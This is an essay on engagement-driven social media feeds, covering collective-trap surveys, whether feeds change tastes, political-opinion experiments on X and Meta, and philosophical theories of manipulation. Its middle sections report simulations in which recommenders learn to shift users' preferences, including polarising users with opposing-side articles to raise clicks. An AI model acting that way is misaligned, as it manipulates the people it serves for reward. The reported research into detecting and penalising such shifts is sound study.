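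Among the students, 60% of TikTok users preferred a month without it on campus, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures were 46% and 57%. Some TikTok users may want a shared break from the app and be glad to have it back, so the 60% figure is not the share who wish it did not exist.

A collective trap also can't explain everyone's behaviour. When students ranked three options, 33% of TikTok users put leaving by themselves first, ahead of everyone leaving and nobody leaving. They can already do that, so habit or weak self-control may be keeping them on the platform.

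Among Instagram users who would prefer a world without it, 76% said they stayed for fear of missing out and 11% mentioned addiction. Among TikTok users who felt the same way about that platform, 40% cited fear of missing out and 33% addiction. The Instagram answers fit a collective trap better than the TikTok answers do, since many TikTok users seem to have a problem that would remain if their friends left.

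### What freedom to leave proves

A student can be trapped on TikTok without being manipulated. The company may have told her nothing false, and its recommender system may show her exactly the videos she would choose on reflection. But it would be misleading to say that the company serves her, because she would be better off if nobody on her campus used TikTok. Since other students do use it, each visit helps her, but mainly by sparing her a loss that their use creates.

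The student is free to leave TikTok but stays because −$24 is better than −$79. Her choice shows that she prefers using it to being the only one without it, but to know whether she gains from its existence, we would have to compare −$24 with $0. Defenders of platforms argue that people would leave if an app were not worth their time, but people who wish the app did not exist may stay for the same reason she does. Daily user counts and retention therefore cannot show whether users gain from a platform's existence, even when nobody has a self-control problem.

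Estimates of a platform's value to society can go wrong in the same way. Sunstein notes that multiplying $86 by about 250 million American Facebook users gives $21.5 billion for one month. That total counts relief from being left out as a benefit of Facebook, even though Facebook's popularity causes people to feel left out.

Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies can profit by making life worse for people who don't use their products. Suppose TikTok added a feature that made the student's month off feel $20 worse, at −$99, without improving the app for her. She would then want $75 to leave instead of $55, so she would be less likely to quit, and TikTok would look more valuable on any measure based on her willingness to leave. Outside social media, they give the example of the iPhone, which shows messages from other phones in green bubbles. Some people may buy an iPhone mainly to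 avoid the stigma.

A collective trap doesn't depend on engagement optimisation and could arise on a platform with a chronological feed. Better ranking might make TikTok more enjoyable for the student, but it might also keep her friends there longer and give her more to miss when she is away. A shutdown would free her, but 40% of the TikTok users in the experiment did not want one. More than half of Instagram users did not want a shutdown of that platform, and the median user would have needed to be paid about $10 to accept one.

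## Whether feeds change what users want

The researchers who asked students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram took the students' tastes as given, but a feed might change those tastes. If it does, a company could show people exactly what they want and still be criticised for helping to shape what they want. Such a change is hard to prove because two more benign processes produce almost the same patterns in the data.

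### Learning, discovery and change

The woman in the earlier example watched a few clips about allotments and kept an allotment a year later. Perhaps she had always liked gardening and the system took a year to detect this. Perhaps she would always have liked it but only discovered this when she tried it. Or perhaps the clips gave her a new taste.

Suppose the app had shown her its best allotment clip on the first day. If the system learned a taste she already knew she had, she would have expected to enjoy the clip and been right. If she discovered her taste through the app, she would have expected to find the clip dull but enjoyed it. If her taste changed, the clip would have bored her then, even though she enjoys it now. The platform's records can't show which of these is true, because the app didn't show her the clip that day.

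Users with identical click records can have different interests. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students, Alice and Bob, who each click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob has spotted his friends in the cover photos. If both were avidly reading national politics a year later, Bob would have changed or discovered something and Alice might not have, but the platform would have started with the same three clicks for each.

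### Tastes that people have yet to discover

A person's behaviour can shift a good deal while her tastes stay the same. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who has fixed tastes but doesn't know what they are. After each experience she feels a certain amount of satisfaction:

u = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + ε

Each x is the amount of a good she has just consumed, and each β is what she really gets from one unit of it. She knows the baseline α, and ε is random variation, such as her mood that day. She estimates the βs from everything she has consumed so far, much as a statistician would fit a regression.

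Suppose a jazz track is worth 3 to a listener and a piece of film music is worth 1, but she has the two values the wrong way round. Her streaming service always plays one of each. Leaving aside the baseline and her mood, she expects a total of 4 and gets 4, so she never notices her mistake. If the service then plays only jazz, she expects 1, gets 3 and starts to revise her opinion. To an outsider, the service seems to have given her a taste for jazz, but she already valued it more than she realised.

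Della Lena and colleagues prove that a provider who knows both her tastes and her mistakes can use combinations like this to stop her learning while still selling to her. A provider who knows neither can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations she has seen most often, or speed it up by breaking them apart.

More experience therefore doesn't guarantee better self-knowledge. Suppose she listens to ten sessions of music. In the table, her uncertainty is the variance of her estimates, in units of the variance of ε.

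| Ten sessions | Uncertainty about jazz | Uncertainty about film music |
|---|---|---|
| Five of jazz alone, five of film music alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nine of both together, one of jazz alone | 1.00 | 1.11 |

With the mixed sessions she hears jazz twice as often, yet she is five times as uncertain about how much she likes it.

The model assumes that tastes are fixed, so it can't show that real tastes are. But it is a good reason not to treat new behaviour, or even new survey answers, as proof that someone's tastes have changed. In the model, a service can also fail a user without changing her tastes, by keeping her mistaken about what they are.

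### How an incentive to change tastes arises

If tastes do change with exposure, a system that maximises engagement over a long enough period may do better by changing them.

Suppose a user's taste is 0.8 for topic A and 0.2 for topic B. Each item she sees moves her taste a fifth of the way towards its topic, so after one item about B her taste is 0.36 for B and 0.64 for A. The number of minutes she spends on an item about A equals her taste for A. B is more gripping for people who like it, so she spends 1.5 times her taste for B, in minutes, on an item about B. The table compares a feed that shows only A with one that shows only B.

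| Items shown | Minutes on A alone | Minutes on B alone |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.33 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 9.11 | 9.64 |

She spends 0.3 minutes on the first item in the B feed, compared with 0.8 on an item about A. But her taste for B grows quickly, and by the fifth item she spends 1.01 minutes on B, compared with 0.92 on the A feed. The B feed's total viewing time overtakes the A feed's at the ninth item. After ten items about B, her taste for B has risen from 0.2 to 0.91.

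A system that looks only one item ahead always shows her A, while one that compares the two feeds' totals over ten items shows her B. Nobody has told the second system to change her tastes, and it doesn't need to represent them. It only needs to learn that showing B leads to more engagement later.

The result depends on how fast tastes change. If each item moved her taste by a fiftieth instead of a fifth, the A feed would lead by 8.17 minutes to 4.02 after ten items, and the B feed would not overtake it until the 81st. Eighty-one items isn't many on a short-video app, but the system would have to plan much further ahead and accept worse results for longer.

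Engineers can train systems to plan ahead with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequence of actions earns the most reward over time. According to *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), YouTube and Meta have done notable work on using this method for recommendations.

### Incentives that nobody programmed

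*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows why a system may learn to change its users even if, as a precaution, it is built to consider only their next reaction. A system that has to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by making better predictions or by making its users easier to predict. A system that considers only the next reaction normally has no way to learn that the second method works. But engineers can accidentally expose it to that incentive when they change how they train it, even if they don't change its goal.

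Krueger and colleagues tested this with a game in which a program either cooperates or defects in every round. Defecting adds half a point to its reward now, while cooperating adds a full point in the next round. A program trained to maximise only its current reward should always defect, and most programs trained this way did. The researchers then trained many copies at once and, at regular intervals, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large groups, many of the programs learned to cooperate. Each program was still trained to maximise only its current reward, but the selection favoured those that were benefiting from their own past cooperation.

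They then simulated a news service. Showing an article always made users more interested in its topic, and users returned more often if they liked the article at the top. When the researchers selected among 20 copies of the recommender in the same way, its predictions improved faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Selection caused extra drift only when the recommenders were already more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate ones were not capable enough to benefit from shifting users' interests.

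The mix of users also changed, and usually ended up as a single type. A real platform could become more extreme in this way without changing anyone's preferences, if its moderate users left. To detect preference change, researchers therefore have to follow the same people over time.

A/B tests also select among versions of a system. X's published formula scores each post by the viewer's predicted reactions to it, so it appears to account only for short-term effects. But if staff choose the formula's weights by comparing usage over several months, they could pick weights that shift users' tastes in a profitable direction, without anyone noticing that this is why those weights did better. The simulation makes this plausible, but it is not evidence that any company has done it.

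As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving each copy to a different group of users so that it could not benefit from its own influence. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "user tampering" when a system's recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make if its recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. The B feed meets this definition. If the user's tastes were fixed, she would spend 8 minutes on ten items about A and only 3 minutes on ten about B, so the system would never choose B.

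Their simulated recommender gives each user 30 recommendations, each for an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Whenever a partisan user sees an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on their own side's articles rises, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that seeing opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

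The system learned to exploit the rule. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and for the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't use this strategy on centrists, whom the rule did not affect, but it did use it on new users whose preferences had not appeared in training.

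The gain was small. A crude alternative, which made ten random recommendations and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this alarming because training repeatedly produced the harmful strategy even though a safer one was nearly as good. In this simulation at least, a company could also forbid tampering and lose very few clicks.

### Estimating and penalising shifts

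Carroll and colleagues propose that companies predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a different recommender. They also suggest penalising unwanted changes by judging the items a user chose against the tastes she would have had without the recommender's influence.

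In the two-topic example, ten items about B hold the user for 9.64 minutes as her tastes change, but would hold her for only 3 minutes if her tastes had stayed the same. For ten items about A, the figures are 9.11 and 8 minutes. If the company adds each topic's two figures, B scores 12.64 and A scores 17.11, so the system now chooses A.

In practice, Carroll and colleagues use two standards besides engagement: the user's initial tastes and the tastes she would have developed on a random feed, which they call "natural" shifts. They tested this approach on simulated users. The table shows average scores for a short-sighted recommender, one that plans ahead, and one that plans ahead but gives all three measures equal weight.

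| Score for the items users chose | Short-sighted | Plans ahead | Plans ahead, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By users' tastes at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By the tastes a random feed would have given them | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the system that planned ahead raised engagement by moving users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy. The short-sighted system also moved users in that direction, though less, so tastes can shift even when the system has no incentive to change them. The penalty largely prevented these shifts. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was nearly 30%, which few companies would consider small.

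When the researchers had to estimate users' tastes from behaviour, the method still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one. But it overestimated the unpenalised system's total score, putting it at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36.

A random feed is also an odd standard for what is natural, because the tastes it produces depend on what other people happened to upload. If half the available items were about A and half about B, a random feed would pull the user's taste for A from 0.8 towards 0.5. If nine-tenths were about B, the feed would pull that taste towards 0.1. Carroll and colleagues use random feeds as a practical substitute for a person who could see everything and decide for herself, and they accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

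All three teams built changeable users into their simulations. Krueger and colleagues made every article increase interest in its topic, Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the rule about polarisation, and Carroll and colleagues designed a setting in which a system that plans ahead could increase engagement by shifting users' tastes. The simulations therefore showed what an engagement-maximising system can learn to do if people change in these ways, but not how much a real feed changes anybody. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how often undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

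### Experiments on political opinion

The main experiments on real feeds have measured political opinions rather than tastes. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested whether attitudes changed in Meta's experiment with chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. Switching to a chronological feed reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. It also changed their feeds considerably, with more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. After three months, the researchers found no significant change in how polarised users were on political issues, how they felt about the other side or how much they knew about politics.

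*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could study the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

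People who switched the algorithm on became more conservative on policy and current events, by 0.12 SD on an index of all the questions, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They did not change their party allegiance or their feelings about the other side. People who switched the algorithm off did not detectably change any of their views.

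Gauthier and colleagues think this is because users follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them afterwards. Conservative posts made up 17% of the algorithmic feed and 15% of the chronological one. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The chronological feeds of those who switched also became more conservative, so these users would have kept seeing conservative posts even if they had turned the algorithm off again.

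The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The Meta experiment only switched the algorithm off, and doing that on X had no detectable effect on opinions either. Both teams also found no change in hostility towards the other side. According to the University of St. Gallen, opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may not change within an experiment of a few weeks. The platforms also differ. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts, and another company's might favour both sides equally or neither.

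The effect of switching on the algorithmic feed remains somewhat uncertain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than other users. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but these people may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure, such as how much they like to be in control. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

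Gauthier and colleagues note that studies of YouTube's recommendations have found little evidence of "filter bubbles". That counts against the claim that the algorithm traps people in ever narrower content. It is less informative about whether the videos people see change what they want.

Opinions and tastes are different. Someone may come to distrust Zelensky because she believes new claims about the war, while still wanting peace as much as she did before. If the claims are false, she can complain that they were inaccurate, but that complaint doesn't apply to a taste such as a liking for jazz. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. This is harmless in a simulation that reduces them all to the chance of a click, but evidence that X changed opinions is only indirect evidence that feeds can change tastes.

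The accounts people followed are better evidence of their tastes, because following an account is a request to see more from it. But some users may just have discovered accounts they would have liked all along.

### A campaign that trained the recommender

In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran an experiment that shows how hard it is to separate learning from change. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week, the platform slightly boosted these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. in the feeds of a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once one of the videos had appeared. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

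About 18% of the first group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the second. Instead of going to bed, the first group used the app 14.75% more late at night than the second group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the platform had been showing some people too few celebrity videos for it to learn that they liked them. The campaign gave the system new evidence about these people, and the system adjusted their feeds. In support, they found that the feeds also shifted towards related content, such as games, anime and sport. The more often a category had appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign, the more its share tended to grow. If people had merely enjoyed a novelty, the effect should have faded when the campaign ended and been limited to content like the reminders.

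This is good evidence that the recommender changed what it showed, but weaker evidence about why people stayed up. Users also became more likely to watch the videos they were offered in almost every category. Luo and colleagues attribute this to better matching, but say they can't fully rule out that the celebrities strengthened people's attachment to the platform. One piece of evidence against the attachment explanation is that people watched no more live streams, which a separate system selects. Habit may also have contributed, since Allcott and colleagues found that people who cut their use for a few weeks kept using their phones less afterwards.

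The effect is also surprisingly large. Luo and colleagues estimate that people who saw a reminder because of the campaign, a single video of under thirty seconds, used the app 93% more at night that week. The researchers expected users on whom the system already had a lot of data to respond least. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

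Even if the system did everything Luo and colleagues say, it may not have changed anyone's tastes. Their explanation treats tastes as fixed, and they observed tastes only through what people watched. To test for change, a platform could show a random group of people more of some topic for several months, then let that group and a comparison group try the topic properly outside the feed. If the comparison group soon liked the topic just as much, the feed had mainly helped people discover a taste. If a gap remained, the feed had probably changed people's tastes.

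### Wants that a supplier creates

If such a test showed that feeds change tastes, someone would still have to say which changes are bad, since education, friendship and travel change tastes too.

In one hypothetical case, a man can't stand free jazz, but his streaming service adds one free jazz track a week to his playlists. After a year he loves it and goes to concerts. In another, a woman who has never placed a bet watches football clips every evening. Her feed starts to include tipsters and people celebrating big wins, and after a year she bets every weekend and looks forward to it. Most people would object to the second change but not the first.

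Neither the users' original tastes nor their current ones can explain the difference. Each user originally disliked or ignored what they now enjoy, so both feeds did wrong by the tastes the users started with. Since both users now get what they want, a company that measured success by current preferences would approve of both feeds. It would also approve of a system that made people easier to please.

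In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith challenged economists' common argument that ever greater production is justified because it satisfies people's wants. He argued that producers create many of those wants themselves, through advertising and by encouraging people to keep up with their neighbours. He called this the dependence effect, and said a producer can't claim to be meeting an urgent need that would not exist without the producer. By the same reasoning, satisfying a user's taste for a kind of content is a doubtful benefit if the user cared little for it until the feed promoted it.

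Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that wants can be important even when people learn them from others. He argued that very few wants are innate and that people learn nearly all the rest from the society around them. Music and literature are important, for example, even though nobody would feel a need for them if no one had produced any. Hayek also argued that each producer is only one influence among many and can't determine what people want.

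Hayek is right about jazz. The man's love of it is no less valuable because a streaming service taught it to him. But this defence also applies to the woman's love of betting, so it can't show that the change was good for her. It answers one objection but not others, such as the money she loses. Galbraith is also right on the narrower point that when a company satisfies a want it has created, this doesn't show that it has made anyone better off.

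Hayek's claim about competing influences fits a recommender system less well than a soap manufacturer, because a platform chooses among many producers' work for each user separately and can see how she responds. Still, the X experiment found a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, which is a real influence but far from determining what anyone thinks.

### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that adjust to what people can get. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster argues that satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of how well off people are, because the fox would also be content in a world without grapes. He distinguishes them from deliberate efforts to change one's own desires and from changes that come from experience. A fox who stopped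 wanting grapes because they were out of reach should want them again when somebody lowers the branch, but a fox who had tasted and disliked them would not.

Users can stop wanting content that a platform rarely shows them. Suppose a woman asks for long documentaries, gets ten-second clips and after a few months stops wanting documentaries. If she wants them again once the app starts to offer them, the satisfaction she had reported in surveys was partly resignation. A platform could test for this by restoring neglected kinds of content for a random group of users.

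The idea doesn't explain the jazz or the betting, because nobody took anything away from the man or the woman. Their feeds offered them something new, and they came to want it. Elster's account works better when a feed narrows what people want than when it adds a want they would have been better off without.

### Asking people how they want to change

Another proposal is to consult people's preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin and colleagues, who called in 2022 for a science of preference change, name these "preference-change preferences". Such preferences differ slightly from second-order desires, such as wanting not to want to scroll, because they can concern the process as well as the result. Someone might be happy for a friend's enthusiasm to change her taste in music, but not for an advertiser's repetition to do so.

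This does separate the two cases. If asked in advance, the man might well have said he would like his taste in music to broaden, even towards things he didn't enjoy yet, and the woman might have said she did not want to become someone who bets. A service could ask about such broad changes without predicting the particular song or wager.

The answers will not always be so convenient. Another woman might say that she would love to develop an interest in betting. If it is still wrong to encourage her, the reason must be the likely harm rather than her preferences. People are also often poor judges of tastes they have never had. A man who told the service never to broaden his taste might hear jazz at a friend's house, love it, and regret his instruction.

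A feed can shape these answers too, as it might for the student who watched a year of productivity videos. Asking her before the year began would avoid this problem, but relying on that answer would disregard everything she had sincerely learned since. A company could ask at both times and, if her answers differ, slow down, for instance by showing her a wider mix of videos and asking again a few months later.

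A platform seems to need less permission to help users discover a preference than to change one. Ellie House did not ask Netflix to help her find out that she was bisexual, but if its recommendations only helped her notice something already true of her, they did not replace an old preference with one that suited Netflix better. To rely on this defence, a service has to know whether it is helping users discover their preferences or changing them.

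A company could adapt Carroll and colleagues' method by asking each user which changes she would welcome, instead of treating the effects of a random feed as the safe kind of change. The system might then penalise shifts towards gambling heavily and shifts towards unfamiliar music not at all. Researchers still need to test whether it could predict those shifts in real people, whose tastes don't follow a rule that a researcher has written.

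## Whether engagement-driven design is manipulation

A feed could influence people in ways they would object to if they understood them, even without changing their tastes. Critics call this manipulation. Whether the critics are right depends on how a platform gets people to stay, and only indirectly on how long people stay or what they come to want.

In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish manipulation from persuasion and coercion with the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She persuades them if she points out that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts should bring more commission. Offering overtime pay is also persuasion, because she still appeals openly to what her staff want and leaves the choice to them. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them by leaving them only one acceptable option,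 though they still know why they are working late. If she has no power to sack anyone but makes them think she has, she manipulates them, because she gets her way by interfering with how they decide.

Deception is the easiest form of manipulation to recognise. People also call nagging, flattery and guilt trips manipulative, though none of them requires a false statement. Philosophers disagree about what all these methods have in common.

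### What each theory requires

For Susser and colleagues, manipulation is hidden influence. The target doesn't know what is affecting her decision and couldn't easily find out, and the manipulator intends this. Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, but the definition doesn't require this. A shorter paper by Susser and colleagues, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), does require it. The hidden-influence view is still in use. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of chatbots, adopted a version of it in October.

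Surprisingly, this view can count secretly helping someone do what he thinks he should as manipulation, but not openly tempting him to do otherwise. Suppose a man loves martinis but ought not to drink, and his friends openly parade the finest martinis in front of him until he gives in. Susser and colleagues say these friends have not manipulated him, because he knew what they were doing and could choose whether to resist. On their view, other friends would be manipulating him if they kept him sober by secretly arranging for him to come across articles about the calories in alcohol, even though he thinks he should stay sober.

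Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not "sufficiently engage or appeal to" a person's capacity for reflection. Manipulators often target the impulsive system 1. The influence doesn't have to be hidden, but it must be intentional. Manipulation is a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising at one end and a road sign about deer clearly not manipulative.

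Much depends on the word "sufficiently", because without it a friend who recommends a film in a cheerful voice would be a manipulator. Susser and colleagues object that applying the word requires a moral judgement. If the police have good reason to trick a kidnapper, perhaps they have engaged his reflection as much as they should, and so have not manipulated him. Sunstein had already specified that the word concerns how much reflection takes place, not whether bypassing it is justified. That answers the objection, but it doesn't establish how much reflection is enough.

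In 1996, Robert Noggle defined manipulation as an attempt to make someone fall short of certain ideals for belief, emotion and attention. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. *Interpersonal Manipulation* explains that the ideals that count are the manipulator's own, so a man who passes on a false rumour he believes is not manipulating anyone.

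Noggle's definition fits trickery better than pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone may not give his parents any false beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated March 2026), Noggle has since extended the theory to cover such cases. On his 2025 "Mistake Account", manipulation works by inducing a mistake, which can include acting against one's own better judgement. The parents make this kind of mistake when they buy the phone despite thinking it a bad idea. Critics may doubt that all pressure works like this, since some parents reasonably decide that buying the phone is worth it to end the nagging. But if Noggle is right, exploiting a self-control problem can be manipulation even without a lie.

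Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. On this definition, manipulation can be open and harmless. Parents who distract a toddler to get her into her coat are manipulating her, and Klenk thinks they are often entitled to do so.

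Klenk rejects the hidden-influence view partly because of cases like this one: an employee competing with a recovering alcoholic for a promotion drinks in front of her and offers her drinks, openly hoping she will relapse. Susser and colleagues deny that this is manipulation, since she can see what he is doing, but to Klenk it clearly is. Klenk adds that if manipulation has to stay hidden, a salesman's flattery stops being manipulation once the buyer sees through it. Governments might then prefer to educate the public instead of restraining companies. Susser and colleagues' definition of "manipulative practices" partly answers this, because it covers strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. A company can engage in such a practice even if some of its users see through it.

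### Four features, four theories

Consider how the theories apply to four features:

- A video service plays the next episode after a visible five-second countdown, which viewers can switch off.
- A feed ranks a stranger's angry political post above a friend's holiday photo because it predicts more comments.
- An app holds back the news that two people have liked a user's picture until its model predicts that she is about to leave, then notifies her.
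- A woman asks her language app to count the days in a row on which she practises, and to warn her before she breaks the streak.

The table applies each definition to each feature. The verdicts follow from the definitions, but the philosophers did not give them themselves.

| | Hidden influence | Too little reflection | Induced mistake | Careless influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoplay | No | Slightly | If the company is aiming at people who think they should stop | If the company doesn't care whether it shows viewers a reason to continue |
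| Angry post | Only if the company wants to conceal why it ranks first | To some degree | If the company is trying to provoke unjustified anger | If the company ranks for engagement alone |
| Timed notification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Requested streak | No | No | No | Only if the company doesn't care whether it reminds her why she wanted to practise |

Autoplay is not hidden. Susser and colleagues expect people to be able to rely on ordinary assumptions about why something is there and roughly how it works, not to understand its every psychological effect. Anyone who sees the countdown can guess that it is meant to keep them watching, even if they don't know how much longer it keeps people watching. Susser and colleagues are more suspicious of Uber, which lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended. When drivers tried to log off, the app might show them a message that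 they were just $10 short of a round-looking but arbitrary total.

On Noggle's account, autoplay affects different viewers differently. Someone who wants the next episode makes no mistake by letting it play, while someone who thinks she should be asleep does. For Klenk, what matters is why the company chose the feature. Klenk suggests asking whether the makers of Headspace, a meditation app, would have sent their reminders even if these gave users no reason to meditate. If they would have, because they only wanted people to use the app more, they are manipulating their users. (The article attaches this verdict to the opposite answer, which contradicts its own definition.)

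The angry post is harder to judge. The user knows that software orders her feed, but she may assume the top post is important, when it is there because people like her tend to reply to such posts. The influence is then partly hidden. But on the theory of Susser and colleagues, it is manipulation only if the company also intends to hide it, which is hard to say of X, since it publishes its ranking weights. On Noggle's theory, it matters whether the anger is justified. If the post exposes a real injustice, the reader may be right to be angry, and counting comments does not separate justified anger from unjustified anger. Klenk describes a moderate Republican who knows that Twitter favours emotive posts and that radicals are trying to provoke her, but still feels more resentful after reading their posts. Klenk thinks the radicals manipulate her, and leaves open whether the algorithm does too.

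The timed notification is the clearest case, because people assume a notification arrives when something has happened. Suppose the app added a line saying it had held the news back until the user was about to leave. The influence would no longer be hidden, and the user would no longer have a false belief about the timing. On Noggle's account, the notification would then be manipulative only if the company was relying on the user to stay against her better judgement. On Klenk's, it would be as manipulative as before, because the company's reason for choosing that moment would not have changed.

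The streak works partly because people hate losing what they have built up. Sunstein argues that emphasising losses does not usually amount to manipulation, because people can still weigh their options. The learner may one night do a pointless thirty-second lesson to save her streak. That is arguably a mistake, but the company was not trying to cause it. On Klenk's theory, her request does not settle whether the company manipulated her, because it may have built the feature without caring whether it reminded anyone why they wanted to learn. This seems too harsh if the warning does remind her of a goal she set herself, though Klenk could reply that manipulation in this sense need not be wrong.

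Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is more useful to identify the specific feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether it is a problem. The complaints here are that the notification's delay is concealed and that autoplay has no stopping point. A company could change either feature without an agreed definition of manipulation.

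### The charge, premise by premise

Critics of engagement optimisation can set out their argument like this:

1. Companies keep some features because those features raise engagement.
2. Some of these features work through impulse or error.
3. The companies do not check whether users have reason to stay.
4. Influence of that kind is manipulation.

It follows that companies manipulate users through some of the features they keep to raise engagement.

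A defender can answer that engagement is never the only reason for a feature. Ranking formulas penalise clickbait, and many viewers find autoplay convenient. But the critic's argument requires only that the company would have dropped the feature if engagement had not gone up, which is probably true of many features that have to pass an A/B test. Companies do make exceptions, such as demoting abuse even when this loses them users, so a critic has to make the case for each feature separately. Internal company documents are often the best evidence.

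One objection to the claim about impulse and error is that users know about autoplay and can switch it off. Many of the people who gave it up in the Netflix trial planned to turn it back on, so for them the extra viewing may be a choice. But people can know that a feature exists without knowing how much it affects them, and even those who know may still give in. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, people often overrode time limits they had set for themselves. The evidence that design works through impulse is reasonably good for autoplay but much weaker for infinite scroll and streaks.

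Companies can also say that they do check whether users have reason to stay, through surveys, quality ratings and long-term retention. The premise that they don't is therefore false as a general claim, though it may still be true of particular features. Companies learn little about autoplay or notifications from surveys about individual posts, and a survey is no safeguard if the company would have launched the feature whatever the result.

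This premise also doesn't match Klenk's theory, which is about whether the method shows people their reasons, not whether they have any. A language-learning company might establish that its users benefit from daily practice, then send pictures of a crying cartoon parrot to anyone who misses a day. The users have a reason to practise, but the company is relying on guilt. If it doesn't care whether the parrot reminds them why they wanted to learn, it is still manipulating them in Klenk's sense.

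Finally, defenders can argue that this kind of influence isn't manipulation, since all media seek attention. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, newspapers write headlines to sell copies, and any feed has to put something first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a packed underground train. He can't avoid bumping into people, so he takes the opportunity to knock a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The shove isn't excused by the fact that some bumping was inevitable. Similarly, a feed must have some order, but a company still has to justify the order it chooses.

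The comparison with cliffhangers is more persuasive, because readers know what a cliffhanger is for. Sunstein thinks familiar conventions like this help make ordinary car advertisements acceptable, but that the objection to manipulation grows stronger when the person doing the influencing is self-interested and succeeds in bypassing people's reflection. Platforms can also adapt to each person, which a novelist can't. Susser and colleagues say such targeting makes manipulation more effective and more worrying, though it isn't what makes an influence manipulative.

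Whether the last premise is true depends on the theory of manipulation. On Klenk's, it is true almost by definition if a company disregards whether its methods show people reasons, and the argument doesn't need the claim about impulse. On Noggle's, the company must also be trying to induce a mistake. Sunstein requires someone who intends the influence, and Susser and colleagues require deliberate concealment, which the argument doesn't mention. The charge is therefore easiest to prove on Klenk's theory, but it is also least serious there, because careless influence is often permissible. To show that a company has done wrong, a critic must also show, for example, that it concealed something, caused harm or knew the feature exploited a weakness.

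### When nobody intends the effect

Defenders can also say that nobody at the company set out to exploit anyone. Suppose an automated system tries 400 ways of timing notifications and keeps the one that produces the most use. That one reaches people just as they are about to leave, but no employee ever looks at why it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several possible answers for a similar algorithm. One is that manipulation doesn't require intent. Another is that it does, so this isn't manipulation. A third is that the algorithm manipulates only in a looser sense, and a fourth is that the designers are to blame for not taking enough care to prevent it.

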